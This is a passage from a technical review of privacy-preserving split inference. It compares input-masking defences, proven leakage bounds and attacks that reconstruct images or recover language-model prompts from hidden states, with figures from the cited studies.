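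### What the mask costs the device

On a Coral board, a small computer with a Google chip for neural networks, an ObfNet took 0.2 milliseconds to process a digit, 2.3 for a spoken digit and 11.1 for a sign-language picture. Xu and colleagues state in their introduction that this uses at most 10 millijoules per sample. They estimate energy by multiplying the time by the board's maximum power of 8.5 watts, but that gives about 20 millijoules for speech and 95 for sign language. They print 9.5 for sign language, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The true figures may be lower, since the board does not always draw its maximum power.

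Either way, the mask takes little time to run compared with the full model, which took the same board 14 milliseconds for speech and 100 for sign language. Those times are also short, so the best reason to use a server instead of this board would be to keep the model secret.

PriMask's costs vary much more from task to task:

| Task | Size of remote model | Size of mask | Running the mask on a Pixel 4 phone | Generating a mask | Training the generator |
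|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.08 MB | 0.20 MB | 0.08 ms | 1.5 ms | 70 minutes |
| Activity | 8.35 MB | 1.76 MB | 1.14 ms | 2.3 ms | 95 minutes |
| Environment | 0.06 MB | 0.003 MB | 0.05 ms | 1.6 ms | 10 minutes |
| Drivers | 226 MB | 54 MB | 21 ms | 2.1 s | about 5 days |

The digit mask is larger than the model it feeds, so a device that can run the mask could run the model itself. The driver task is the only realistic case for a remote model, and its mask already takes up 54 megabytes for a small black-and-white picture. The mask connects every input pixel to each of 120 intermediate values, and each of those to every output pixel, so its size grows in proportion to the picture's size. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, the same design would need about 36 million weights, or 145 megabytes. The generator has to output all the mask's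 weights, and it already takes up 3.3 gigabytes for the driver task.

This kind of mask does not reduce the upload size either, because the unchanged model expects an input of the original size. The driver mask expands its 120 numbers back to 57,600 before the phone sends them.

### Later masks and a stronger attack

*OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for language models. A trusted third party trains a network against the frozen remote model and gives it to the users. Each user supplies a secret key that changes how the network alters the data. The key has much the same role as the random numbers from which PriMask generates a mask.

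A mask without such a key can fail completely. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained one for Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights. The model represents each piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers, and the mask adds a learned change to each list. The mask lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 82.3% to 80.7%.

An attacker can break the masking by running their own text through a mask and subtracting the original numbers from the masked ones. The differences are examples of the change the mask makes. Nearly all of this change lay along 64 directions. The attacker removes those directions from an intercepted message and finds the piece of text that best matches what remains. This recovered all 2,794 pieces in the test prompts.

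Roopa and Roopa also showed that the attacker does not need the victim's own mask. In all 42 combinations they tried, the attacker studied one mask and recovered everything from another trained by the same recipe. Different random starts had not made the masks different enough to prevent this. The result matters for ObfNet and PriMask, which both rely on differences between masks. The attack does not apply to them directly, because it exploits a mask that adds something to the original data, whereas those systems replace the data with the output of a narrow network. But Jiang and colleagues tested collusion only with ordinary decoders and classifiers, and did not look for structure shared by all the masks.

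A secret key protects inputs only if the attacker doesn't have it. According to Roopa and Roopa, attackers in the *OSNIP* tests always succeeded with the right key and never with the wrong one. ObfNet gives the server the equivalent of every key, so by that standard it would not protect inputs from the server.

Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, train a small network on the device to recover accuracy lost when the device adds random noise to its features. The network does not hide anything itself. It sits after an ordinary client part and learns from the server's gradients, while the rest of the model stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the network was about 88% at a noise standard deviation of 1.0, while accuracy without it fell below 50% at 1.1.

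The attacker's SSIM dropped to about 0.04 at that noise level, with or without the extra network. However, Okada and Nishio trained the attacker on features without noise and did not give it the extra network. A real server could train its decoder on noisy features. The method also doesn't prevent the extra network from making the features larger, in which case the same noise would hide less of them. That would help the server's model and might help an attacker just as much.

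### The server still sees the answer

Neither ObfNet nor PriMask is designed to hide the server's answer. Xu and colleagues argue that people who join such a service should not expect the result to be private. That may be reasonable for a spoken digit, but the answer can be the most sensitive part. *Salted Inference* (Malekzadeh and Kawsar, 2023) gives the examples of a service that estimates credit scores and an app that checks a photograph of someone's skin, where the server would still see the diagnosis even if the photograph were perfectly masked.

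One remedy is to keep the last layers on the device as well as the first. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls this a U-shaped split. The server runs only the middle layers and returns their output, which the device uses to compute the answer. *LightSplit* uses the same arrangement during training to keep the labels private.

This works only if the server's operator does not have the last layers. A company that trained the whole model can run its own copy of them on the output it has just computed. If the model's owner rents the server, inferring labels is harder for the operator but still possible, because features of the same category tend to resemble each other. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) clusters features by this resemblance to infer their labels, both during and after training. In *Passive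 Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), the server trains its own substitute for the missing layers.

Malekzadeh and Kawsar instead let the server compute the answer but scramble what it means. For each input, the device picks a secret number s, which they call the salt, and feeds it into one of the early layers along with the data. They train the network so that the salt shifts the categories:

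$$y_s=(y+s)\bmod K$$

Here y is the true category, K is the number of categories, and "mod K" means that counting restarts at 0 after K − 1. With ten categories, a picture in category 3 and a salt of 4 produce the answer 7. The device subtracts 4 and gets 3. If every salt is equally likely, the server can't learn anything about the true category from the winning category alone.

However, the server computes a score for every category, not just the winner, and the shift keeps the categories in the same circular order. If pictures of cats usually have "dog" as the second choice, the number of positions between the two highest-scoring categories stays the same whatever the salt, which may help the server guess the salt.

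The server also receives the features, which is a more serious problem. A company that trained the network can produce features from its own pictures with every possible salt, then train a classifier to recognise the salt or the true category from them. Malekzadeh and Kawsar did not test such an attack. They designed the method for a server that does not try to decode the salt, and they offer no guarantee against one that does.

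In the best results, accuracy fell by one to two points. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network dropped from 88.3% to 87.2% when the salt entered at the 18th layer, and to 84.1% when it entered one block earlier. Malekzadeh and Kawsar expect an earlier salt to be harder to infer, because more layers mix it with the picture. The device has to run every layer up to the salt and preferably several more, so it runs well over half of the network in the more accurate version. On motion data with 13 activities, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.8%. With 100 categories, they could not reach a useful accuracy.

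Salted Inference also needs a newly trained model, so it cannot protect the answers of an unchanged one. *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation* (2024) avoids retraining by having the device send decoy texts, both alone and joined to the real text, and work out the real answer from the replies. Each answer takes 2mn requests for n groups of m decoys, so ten groups of five would take 100 requests.

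## How much accuracy must privacy cost, and can privacy be guaranteed?

In most split inference systems, the server obtains the answer to the task, and a mask is meant to keep it from obtaining any other information. A device with unlimited computing power could achieve this without losing accuracy by running the whole network and sending only the answer, but it would not need a server. A device that stops after a few layers has to send features that the server can use to compute the answer, and these usually contain other details too. Information theory sets limits on how much of that detail a mask can remove and how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

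### Counting what the features reveal

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If p(x) is the probability of each possible input x, the entropy of the input X is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Eight equally likely pictures have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who has the features Z:

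$$H(X\mid Z)=-\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\log_2 p(x\mid z)$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$$

If the features narrow the eight pictures down to two, the conditional entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 bits.

The conditional entropy H(X|Z) limits how often an attacker can succeed. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) applies a standard result, Fano's inequality, to split inference. With N possible inputs, an attacker guesses wrong with probability at least (H(X|Z) − 1)/log₂N. If there are 1,024 equally likely pictures and 6 bits of uncertainty remain, every attacker is wrong at least half the time. However, nobody can list all possible photographs of a street, so the inequality is hard to use for certifying a real mask.

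### Why deeper layers can still be easy to invert

A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Let Z₁ be the output of an early layer and Z₂ the output of a later one. The information in both together can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;Z_1)+I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_2)+I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)$$

The second term on the left is the information Z₂ adds about X for someone who already has Z₁. It is zero, because that person can compute Z₂ by running the layers in between. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z₁) is at least as large as I(X;Z₂), which is the data-processing inequality.

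The inequality still allows a layer to keep all the information it receives. For example, a layer that doubles every number discards nothing, and an attacker can undo it by halving. According to Liu and colleagues, residual connections bring layers closer to being reversible, so information declines slowly with depth. In parts of IR-152 and ResNet-50, reconstructions improved slightly at deeper splits. The later features cannot have contained more information, but a decoder could evidently make better use of what they contained.

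The number of bits is also a poor indicator of which details remain. Identifying one of the 211 people in Hoefler and colleagues' face gallery takes fewer than 8 bits, so a mask could remove nearly all the information in a photograph and still reveal who is in it. Conversely, if every picture produces different features, the conditional entropy is zero even if nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a picture from its features.

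Liu and colleagues use entropy to explain why features become harder to invert once they represent categories. For D features whose squared distance from their category's average is R² on average, the entropy within the category is at most

$$\frac{D}{2}\log_2\!\left(\frac{2\pi e R^2}{D}\right)$$

The limit holds because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given spread. Halving all the distances lowers the limit by one bit per feature. The formula treats features as continuous, so it needs a correction for their limited numerical precision before it limits the information they contain. Even the corrected limit does not directly restrict how well an attacker can reconstruct a picture.

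### What the answer gives away

Suppose half of all people have a private attribute, and it matches the task's correct answer for 90% of people. An attacker can use the server's answer to guess the attribute. If the server is always right, the guess is right 90% of the time, however well the mask hides everything else. The attribute has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the answer leaves 0.47 bits, so features that determine the answer must reveal at least 0.53 bits about the attribute.

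If the server is wrong in a fraction e of cases, the attacker's guess is still right at least 90% − e of the time, so each point of reduction in the attacker's accuracy below 90% requires giving up at least one point of server accuracy. With a 95% accurate server, the attacker is right at least 85% of the time. Reducing the attacker's accuracy to 50%, which is no better than random guessing, would require the server to be wrong at least 40% of the time.

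Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a general limit of this kind. They measure the attacker's advantage, meaning how much more often the attacker says "yes" for people with the attribute than for people without it. If the advantage is small enough, the server's error rates for the two groups must satisfy

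$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{\mathrm{JS}}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\right)^2$$

Here d_JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how differently the correct answers are distributed in the two groups. In the 90% example with an advantage of zero, the theorem shows that the error rates must add up to at least 0.27. The direct argument gives a minimum of 0.80, so the theorem's bound is correct but far from tight in this case. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, 2020) describes the best possible combinations of accuracy and secrecy more fully. It gives an exact boundary when the server predicts a number and a partial one when the server chooses a category.

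In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use the term "fundamental leakage" for the information that a task's answer itself reveals. In the face dataset they used, the labels "attractive" and "male" were correlated, so a service that rated attractiveness would also reveal something about gender.

They also prove that useful features usually reveal more than this minimum. If the features make the server twice as accurate as always guessing the most common answer, then for at least one attribute they also make an attacker twice as accurate as one who knows only the correct answer. The proof assumes that every answer is possible for every picture, as with subjective labels. If the picture fully determines the answer, the device can avoid the limit by computing the answer itself and sending only that. The attribute may also be one that nobody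 cares about.

The researchers experimented with 12 real attributes from a collection of 13,143 face photographs. They trained networks to recognise each one while attackers tried to infer the others from the last layer. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the server's gain on its own task. When the researchers trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another attribute leaked instead.

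A mask can also degrade an attacker's reconstructions only so far. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) averages all the training pictures of each handwritten digit. An attacker who knows only which digit the device processed, about 3.3 bits of information, can submit that average as the reconstruction. For 0, 1 and 7, the average looks much like the original. A mask cannot prevent reconstructions this good while the server still reads the digits accurately. Photographs of cats vary far more, and their average doesn't closely resemble any of them.

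### A guarantee from added noise

If the device adds random noise to its features, it is possible to calculate a minimum reconstruction error for one class of attackers. Take a single input number x and let z = f(x) + n, where n is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of receiving z is −(z − f(x))²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to x, known as the score, is

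$$s=\frac{f'(x)\,(z-f(x))}{\sigma^2}=\frac{f'(x)\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

Fisher information is the average of the squared score. Since n² averages σ², this is

$$\mathcal I(x)=\frac{f'(x)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

It is large when a small change in the input moves the features a long way compared with the noise.

An attack is unbiased if its estimates, averaged over the noise, equal the true x for every possible x. When x rises by a small amount, the average estimate must therefore rise by the same amount, so the covariance between the estimate and the score is 1. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the variance of the estimate multiplied by the Fisher information is at least 1. The MSE is therefore at least 1/𝓘(x), which is the Cramér–Rao bound.

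For z = 2x + n with noise n of variance 1, the slope is 2 and the Fisher information is 4, so an unbiased attacker's MSE is at least 0.25. An attacker can reach this minimum by halving z, which leaves an error of n/2 with variance 0.25.

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, applied this to split inference. For an input of d numbers, let J be the table of slopes showing how each feature responds to each input number. Diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL) is

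$$\mathrm{dFIL}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(J^{\top}J)}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

where Tr(JᵀJ) is the sum of all the squared slopes. An unbiased attacker's MSE is at least 1/dFIL. The device can choose the noise to reach any target: in the example above, noise of variance 4 would lower dFIL from 4 to 1 and raise the minimum error to 1.

Large amounts of noise ruin accuracy, so Maeng and colleagues added a narrow layer that passes fewer features and a training loss that favors features that are large relative to the noise that must be added. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023), Maeng, Guo and colleagues also added noise during training. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which was about 93% without noise.

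| Split | Target 1/dFIL | 2022, noise only | 2022, both changes | 2023, noise in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first convolution | 10 | 9.9% | 13.6% | 74.4% |
| After first convolution | 100 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 58.0% |
| After block 4 | 10 | 17.8% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| After block 4 | 100 | 11.5% | 47.7% | 84.3% |
| After block 6 | 10 | 91.3% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| After block 6 | 100 | 70.9% | 84.5% | 87.6% |

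The gains between 2022 and 2023 may not come only from the new training, because the two papers also report different results for noise alone. In both, the accuracy loss depends heavily on where the network is split. A device that runs most of the network can meet a strict privacy target while losing little accuracy, but accuracy drops sharply when the device runs only one convolution layer, even with the better method.

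### Where the guarantee stops

The Cramér–Rao bound gives no protection for an ordinary network without noise, because the minimum error falls to zero as σ does. Calculating the bound requires smooth layers, so Maeng and colleagues replaced activation functions such as ReLU with smooth ones, and max pooling with average pooling.

A more serious limit is that real attackers are biased, because they know what inputs usually look like. Suppose the attacker in the example knows that x is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. By ignoring z and always answering 0.5, they get an MSE of 0.04, far below the supposed minimum of 0.25. Similarly, a sensible attacker would not make errors as large as the table's targets of 10 and 100. The 2022 tests rescaled the pictures to a variance of 1, so an attacker who always guessed the average colour would get an error of about 1.

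dFIL may still help to compare masks. In Maeng and colleagues' 2022 tests, unbiased attacks on handwritten digits and on a film recommender stayed above the bound. With an attacker who favoured smooth images, lower dFIL generally meant a lower SSIM on CIFAR-10. But after the latest split the attacker failed at every dFIL they tried, even where the measure indicated a serious leak.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, convert Fisher information into an entropy. They assume that the best unbiased attacker's reconstructions are normally distributed around the true input, with the smallest spread that the Cramér–Rao bound allows. Their measure, FSInfo, is the negative of that distribution's entropy, divided by the number of input values:

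$$\mathrm{FSInfo}=-\frac{1}{2d}\,\mathbb E\left[d\ln(2\pi e)-\ln\det\mathcal I(x)\right]$$

A higher value means more leakage. For z = 2x + n, the value is about −0.73. To save time, Deng and colleagues first shrink the images, then keep only the diagonal of the information matrix.

FSInfo correlated more strongly with the error of an attacker's trained decoder than dFIL, distance correlation or estimated mutual information did, with a correlation of 0.99 on both VGG-5 and ResNet-18. But each correlation comes from only four split points, and almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate well with that error.

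FSInfo also depends on noise that an undefended device does not send, so Deng and colleagues have to assume some to calculate it. After they trained VGG-5 with NoPeek, FSInfo was higher at the fifth split point than at the fourth, even though the data-processing inequality means the actual information cannot have increased. This may be because the later layer made its outputs larger, so the same assumed noise hid less of them.

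FSInfo also only makes sense for unbiased attackers, because it measures an attacker's success by how little their reconstructions of a given picture vary. An attacker who submits the same grey square every time would score as successful despite having learned nothing about the picture.

### Bounds for attackers who know what pictures look like

Maeng and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2023 to attackers with any prior knowledge, using a result called the van Trees inequality. It adds a second term for what the attacker knew in advance:

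$$\mathrm{MSE}\ge\frac{1}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{dFIL}]+\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d}$$

The matrix S measures how sharply an input's probability changes as the input changes, and so how much the attacker can guess without any features. For an x with a standard deviation of 0.2, S is 1/0.04 = 25. Adding the 4 from the features gives a minimum error of 1/29, or about 0.034. The attacker's error without any features was 0.04, so sending z does little harm in this case. Used this way, dFIL measures how much the features add to what the attacker already knew.

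For photographs, nobody knows S exactly. Maeng and colleagues estimated it from data after adding noise to the pictures themselves, because the inequality requires a smooth distribution. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, their attacks on CIFAR-10 never did better than the bound. When they reduced the noise to 0.01, some attacks beat it. Since the inequality is a theorem, the error is probably in the estimate of S.

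Xia and colleagues prove another bound that holds for every attacker:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\ge\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2H(X\mid Z)/d}$$

Here H is the continuous version of entropy, with natural logarithms. Each additional bit of uncertainty per pixel value quadruples the minimum error. Computing that minimum requires the entropy of the pictures themselves, which nobody can calculate, so Xia and colleagues substitute a constant. This is enough to compare masks on the same data, but it does not give a minimum error for any of them.

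The newest bounds come from Hwang and colleagues, who take account of which directions the features reveal. Suppose an input has two numbers, and the attacker's prior knowledge contributes 1 to the information about each. The features contribute 99 for the first number and nothing for the second, for totals of 100 and 1. The 2023 bound adds these up and gives a minimum error of 2/101, or about 0.02. But the attacker still knows nothing new about the second number. The new bound inverts each total before averaging:

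$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{100}+\tfrac11\right)=0.505$$

This approach also works without noise. The attacker then learns the first number exactly, but the minimum error is still 0.5 because the features contain no information about the second. Samragh and colleagues' mask uses this null space. The bound counts only directions that have no effect on the client part's output for practically every picture. If these directions differ from picture to picture, the minimum error can fall to zero.

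No attack in Hwang and colleagues' main tests on digits and CIFAR-10 beat these bounds. For linear client parts that discard information, the bounds were much tighter than the 2023 version. For trained networks split at later layers, attackers did far worse than the bound allowed, so the bound may be loose or the attacks may have been weak. Hwang and colleagues also derive a bound on LPIPS, but it is even looser.

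Some approximation remains here too, because few directions have a sensitivity of exactly zero. Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as ignored if its sensitivity is below a ten-thousandth of the largest. When they raised this threshold to a hundredth, attacks did better than the noise-free bounds allow. With a threshold of zero, the bounds always held but were very loose.

To make the results easier to interpret, they compare each bound with its ceiling, the value it would have if the features contained no information. The ratio to ceiling (RTC) is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by the bound. In the example with one number, it is ln(0.04/0.034), or about 0.16. On CIFAR-10, attackers recovered little of the picture when the RTC was below 0.01. Some handwritten digits were still recognisable at 0.005, so the safe value depends on the data.

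A minimum reconstruction error does not protect private attributes. For these, Zhao and colleagues prove that any attacker with no outside information about the person is wrong at least this often:

$$\frac{H(A\mid Z)}{2\log_2\left(6/H(A\mid Z)\right)}$$

where A is the attribute. In the 90% example, features that reveal only the correct answer leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 6.4%. The true figure is 10%. In practice, however, Zhao and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the loss of their own simulated attacker. If that attacker is weak, the estimate is too high and so is the supposed guarantee.

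Differential privacy, a stricter kind of guarantee that also relies on noise, limits how much the features may differ between any two inputs.

### What a fair test of a mask requires

Since the proven bounds are loose or depend on estimates, the evidence for most masks comes from attacks. Nearly every mask has a setting that trades accuracy for privacy, so attack results should be reported as a curve. A single result at 75% accuracy cannot be compared fairly with one at 90%. Xia and colleagues varied the noise variance from 0.001 to 0.5, trained a network at each level and plotted accuracy against the attacker's MSE. One mask is better than another if its attacker does worse at the same accuracy, with the same network, split point and pixel scale.

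At every point on the curve, the tester has to train new attackers on the masked features, including any noise the device adds. An attacker trained on ordinary features may fail only because the masked ones are unfamiliar. The attackers also need auxiliary data, preferably in several amounts, and it matters whether these data include the victim's own pictures. Against the ResSFL defence, Xia and colleagues' decoder had an MSE of 0.0146 on the pictures used to train it and 0.0240 on new ones, so people whose pictures the attacker already has are less protected.

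Different attacks work best at different points on the privacy-accuracy curve. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, searching for the input with a learned model of real pictures worked better than a trained decoder when the client's part of the network kept most of the information, but worse when it discarded a lot. A fair evaluation therefore uses the most successful attack at each point, and it tests attribute inference separately from reconstruction.

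The results also need to be compared with what an attacker could achieve without the features. For reconstruction, the attacker could simply submit the average input. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so submitting the average colour gives an MSE of about 0.06. The most private setting in Xia and colleagues' main comparison reached 0.0355, so the attacker still did much better than that guess. An attacker who does worse than the average input, as several did in PriMask's tests, has a poor attack or a scaling error. The average picture for the correct category is a stricter comparison, since the server obtains the answer anyway.

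For attributes, Stadler and colleagues use a baseline attacker who sees only the correct answer to the task. This separates what the mask leaks from what the answer itself reveals. In the 90% example, an attacker with 91% accuracy would be far more accurate than a coin toss, but the mask would be responsible for only one percentage point.

Averages can hide serious failures. If an attacker's MSE is 0.05 on 99 pictures and zero on the hundredth, the average is still 0.0495, though one user has no privacy. The bounds also apply to the average over all inputs, so the error on an individual picture may fall below them. A test should therefore also report the best reconstructions, such as the most accurate 1%, and the results for the groups or individuals that the mask protects least. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL separately for each input so that a system can detect leaky inputs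 and treat them differently. However, if the device adds more noise to those inputs, the amount of noise may itself reveal something about the picture.

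## Does masking work when the remote model is a language model?

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. Each layer then turns these lists into new ones, called hidden states. A device that runs the first few layers sends the server one hidden state per token.

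The fixed vocabulary lets an attacker turn an approximate answer into an exact one. Suppose a model had only three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). An attacker who estimates an embedding as (0.8, 0.3) picks the nearest token, the first, and recovers the embedding exactly. A pixel estimated at 0.8 when its true value is 1 can't be corrected this way. The attacker can also check a guess by running it through the client part and comparing the hidden states. In models that accept images as well as text, the image patches usually have no such vocabulary, so this correction works only on the text.

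Identifying a token also takes very little information, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, so a mask can delete nearly all of it and still leave enough to identify the token.

How much of the prompt the server needs depends on the task. It can judge whether a film review is positive without the actors' names, but it may need every name, date and dose to draft a letter or answer a medical question. The reply can also reveal the prompt. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older attack, using only the replies of Llama-2-7B, reproduced 16.2% of short prompts word for word. A mask cannot prevent that if the server generates the reply.

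### Different prompts, different hidden states

In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the map from prompts to last-layer hidden states is injective in decoder-only models, under certain conditions. This means that two different prompts never produce exactly the same hidden states:

$$x\neq x'\;\Rightarrow\;H(x)\neq H(x')$$

Here H(x) is the table of hidden states for all the tokens in prompt x. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama compute each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all the conditions. The proof does not cover models that read a text in both directions, such as BERT.

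A decoder-only language model keeps different prompts distinct through its last layer, whereas an image classifier can merge different pictures of a dog in its later layers. Because the language model computes its last layer's output from the earlier layers, those layers must also distinguish the prompts, so no split point hides the prompt by itself.

However, the theorem does not establish how far apart the hidden states of different prompts are. If two prompts' hidden states differ only in the tenth decimal place, rounding or a little noise could make them indistinguishable. The theorem also does not apply to a mask that adds noise or compresses the hidden states through a narrow layer.

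An attacker who knows that only one prompt fits the hidden states still has to find it, but can do so one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker can find that token, keep it fixed and move on to the second. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so finding a ten-token prompt this way takes at most about 500,000 attempts, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of that length.

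### Recovering the prompt

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski tested a faster version of this search on the last layer of GPT-2 small. The attacker, who needs the model's weights, starts with an arbitrary embedding for each position and adjusts it until the model's hidden state matches the stolen one. The attacker then runs the nearest real tokens through the model in order of distance and keeps the first that reproduces the hidden state.

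With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, this recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that most errors were near misses, which a longer list of candidates corrects. The extra adjustments alone, with 2,000 candidates, raised the rate to about 84%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT, the method Nikolaou and colleagues published with their proof, recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 30 for the other method.

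The attacker can tell when the search has gone wrong, because a wrong token leaves a much larger mismatch at that position and all later ones. Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, although users would want these better protected. The tests covered only short English prompts on one small model, and included no defence.

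Dong and colleagues attacked larger models and searched for all the tokens at once. They adjusted the embeddings directly for early layers, but this became unstable for deeper layers, where tiny changes to an embedding had enormous effects on the mismatch. For those layers, they built each embedding from a fixed set of directions taken from the embedding table and limited how much of each direction the search could use.

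The table shows their results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score combines the share of the attacker's guessed tokens that are in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the attacker found.

| What the attacker sees | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states after layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2% |
| After layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6% |
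| After layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| After layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| After layer 32 | 4.0% | 56.0% |
| Only the model's scores for the next token | 25.4% | 75.2% |
| Only the model's replies | 16.2% | 75.9% |

The drop at layer 32 probably comes from a weakness in the search rather than a loss of information. An attacker who sees the last layer's hidden states can compute the next-token scores from them, and an attack using those scores alone gave a better result. A trained attacker's accuracy also falls only slightly with depth. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a network to identify each token from its hidden state in Llama-2-7B. On medical text, it identified 84.7% of tokens correctly after layer 4 and 81.1% after layer 16.

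Long prompts and large models did not stop the attacks either. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9%. On a set of long mental-health prompts, using the same search settings, the F1 was 88.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 78.5% for the 8-billion one.

An attacker without the weights needs suitable training text. Dong and colleagues trained a translation model to turn the hidden states of Llama 3.1 back into prompts. It recovered 61.4% of prompts exactly when they averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training data. On another collection, where prompts averaged 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly, although the F1 was 72.9%. A version trained on general instructions could not meaningfully reconstruct programming prompts.

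### Squeezing the hidden states

Noorbakhsh and colleagues designed privacy adapters for a device that runs the first four layers of a language model. After each of these layers, an adapter compresses every hidden state to a few hundred numbers and expands it back to its original size. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Through adversarial training, the adapters learn to hide the tokens from a simulated attacker while keeping the model's next-token predictions accurate.

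The adapter's output replaces the hidden state. Many other add-ons compute a change and add it to the hidden state, but an attacker can often undo this addition. Two hidden states stay distinguishable if the changes added to them differ by less than the states do. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that additive adapters reduced their simulated attacker's accuracy to about 50%, but an attacker trained afterwards still identified more than 85% of tokens.

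The table gives their results for adapters that compress to 256 numbers, with equal weight on privacy and prediction, against an attacker trained afterwards. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 60 means that its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely tokens.

| Model and text | Tokens recovered, no adapters | Tokens recovered, adapters | Perplexity, no adapters | Perplexity, adapters |
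|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, airline reviews | 92.4% | 63.4% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 88.7% | 53.7% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, legal | 96.7% | 53.8% | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, medical | 97.3% | 41.4% | 25.1 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B, medical | 87.1% | 60.8% | 29.4 | 30.1 |

Even with masking, the attacker recovers around half of the tokens, and Llama-2-7B's predictions become much worse. The result is better for Mistral, where recovery drops by 26 points with almost no increase in perplexity. However, perplexity does not measure whether the model still answers medical questions correctly. The adapters added less than 9% to the running time when the device was a small Jetson computer.

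Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested their own defence, and their summary overstates its performance. Their comparison with other defences lists 50.8% recovery for the airline reviews as the result against a newly trained attacker, but that figure is for the attacker used in training. They also report that strong privacy settings protect sensitive tokens most, with 54 to 58% of them recovered, against 88 to 99% of common ones. They count every token as sensitive except 118 common words and punctuation marks. For the same model and settings, they give overall recovery rates below 45%. An average cannot be lower than both of its parts, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same attack.

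The guarantee derived from the adapter's width offers no practical protection, because 256 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits, and identifying one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15. The protection comes from the information the adapter learns to discard, which can be measured only by attacking it.

### Learned changes to the embeddings

The Stained Glass Transform, which Protopia AI sells, changes the embeddings before the first layer. Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, describe it as

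$$\tilde x=x+\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u$$

where x is the prompt's embeddings and u is fresh random noise. A small transformer reads the whole prompt and computes both the shift μ and the strength of the noise σ, so the same word changes differently in different prompts. The user needs only the embedding table and this transformer, and the server runs the complete model without modification. Because the split comes before the first layer, the device does not have to take part each time the model generates a token, as it would with a deeper split.

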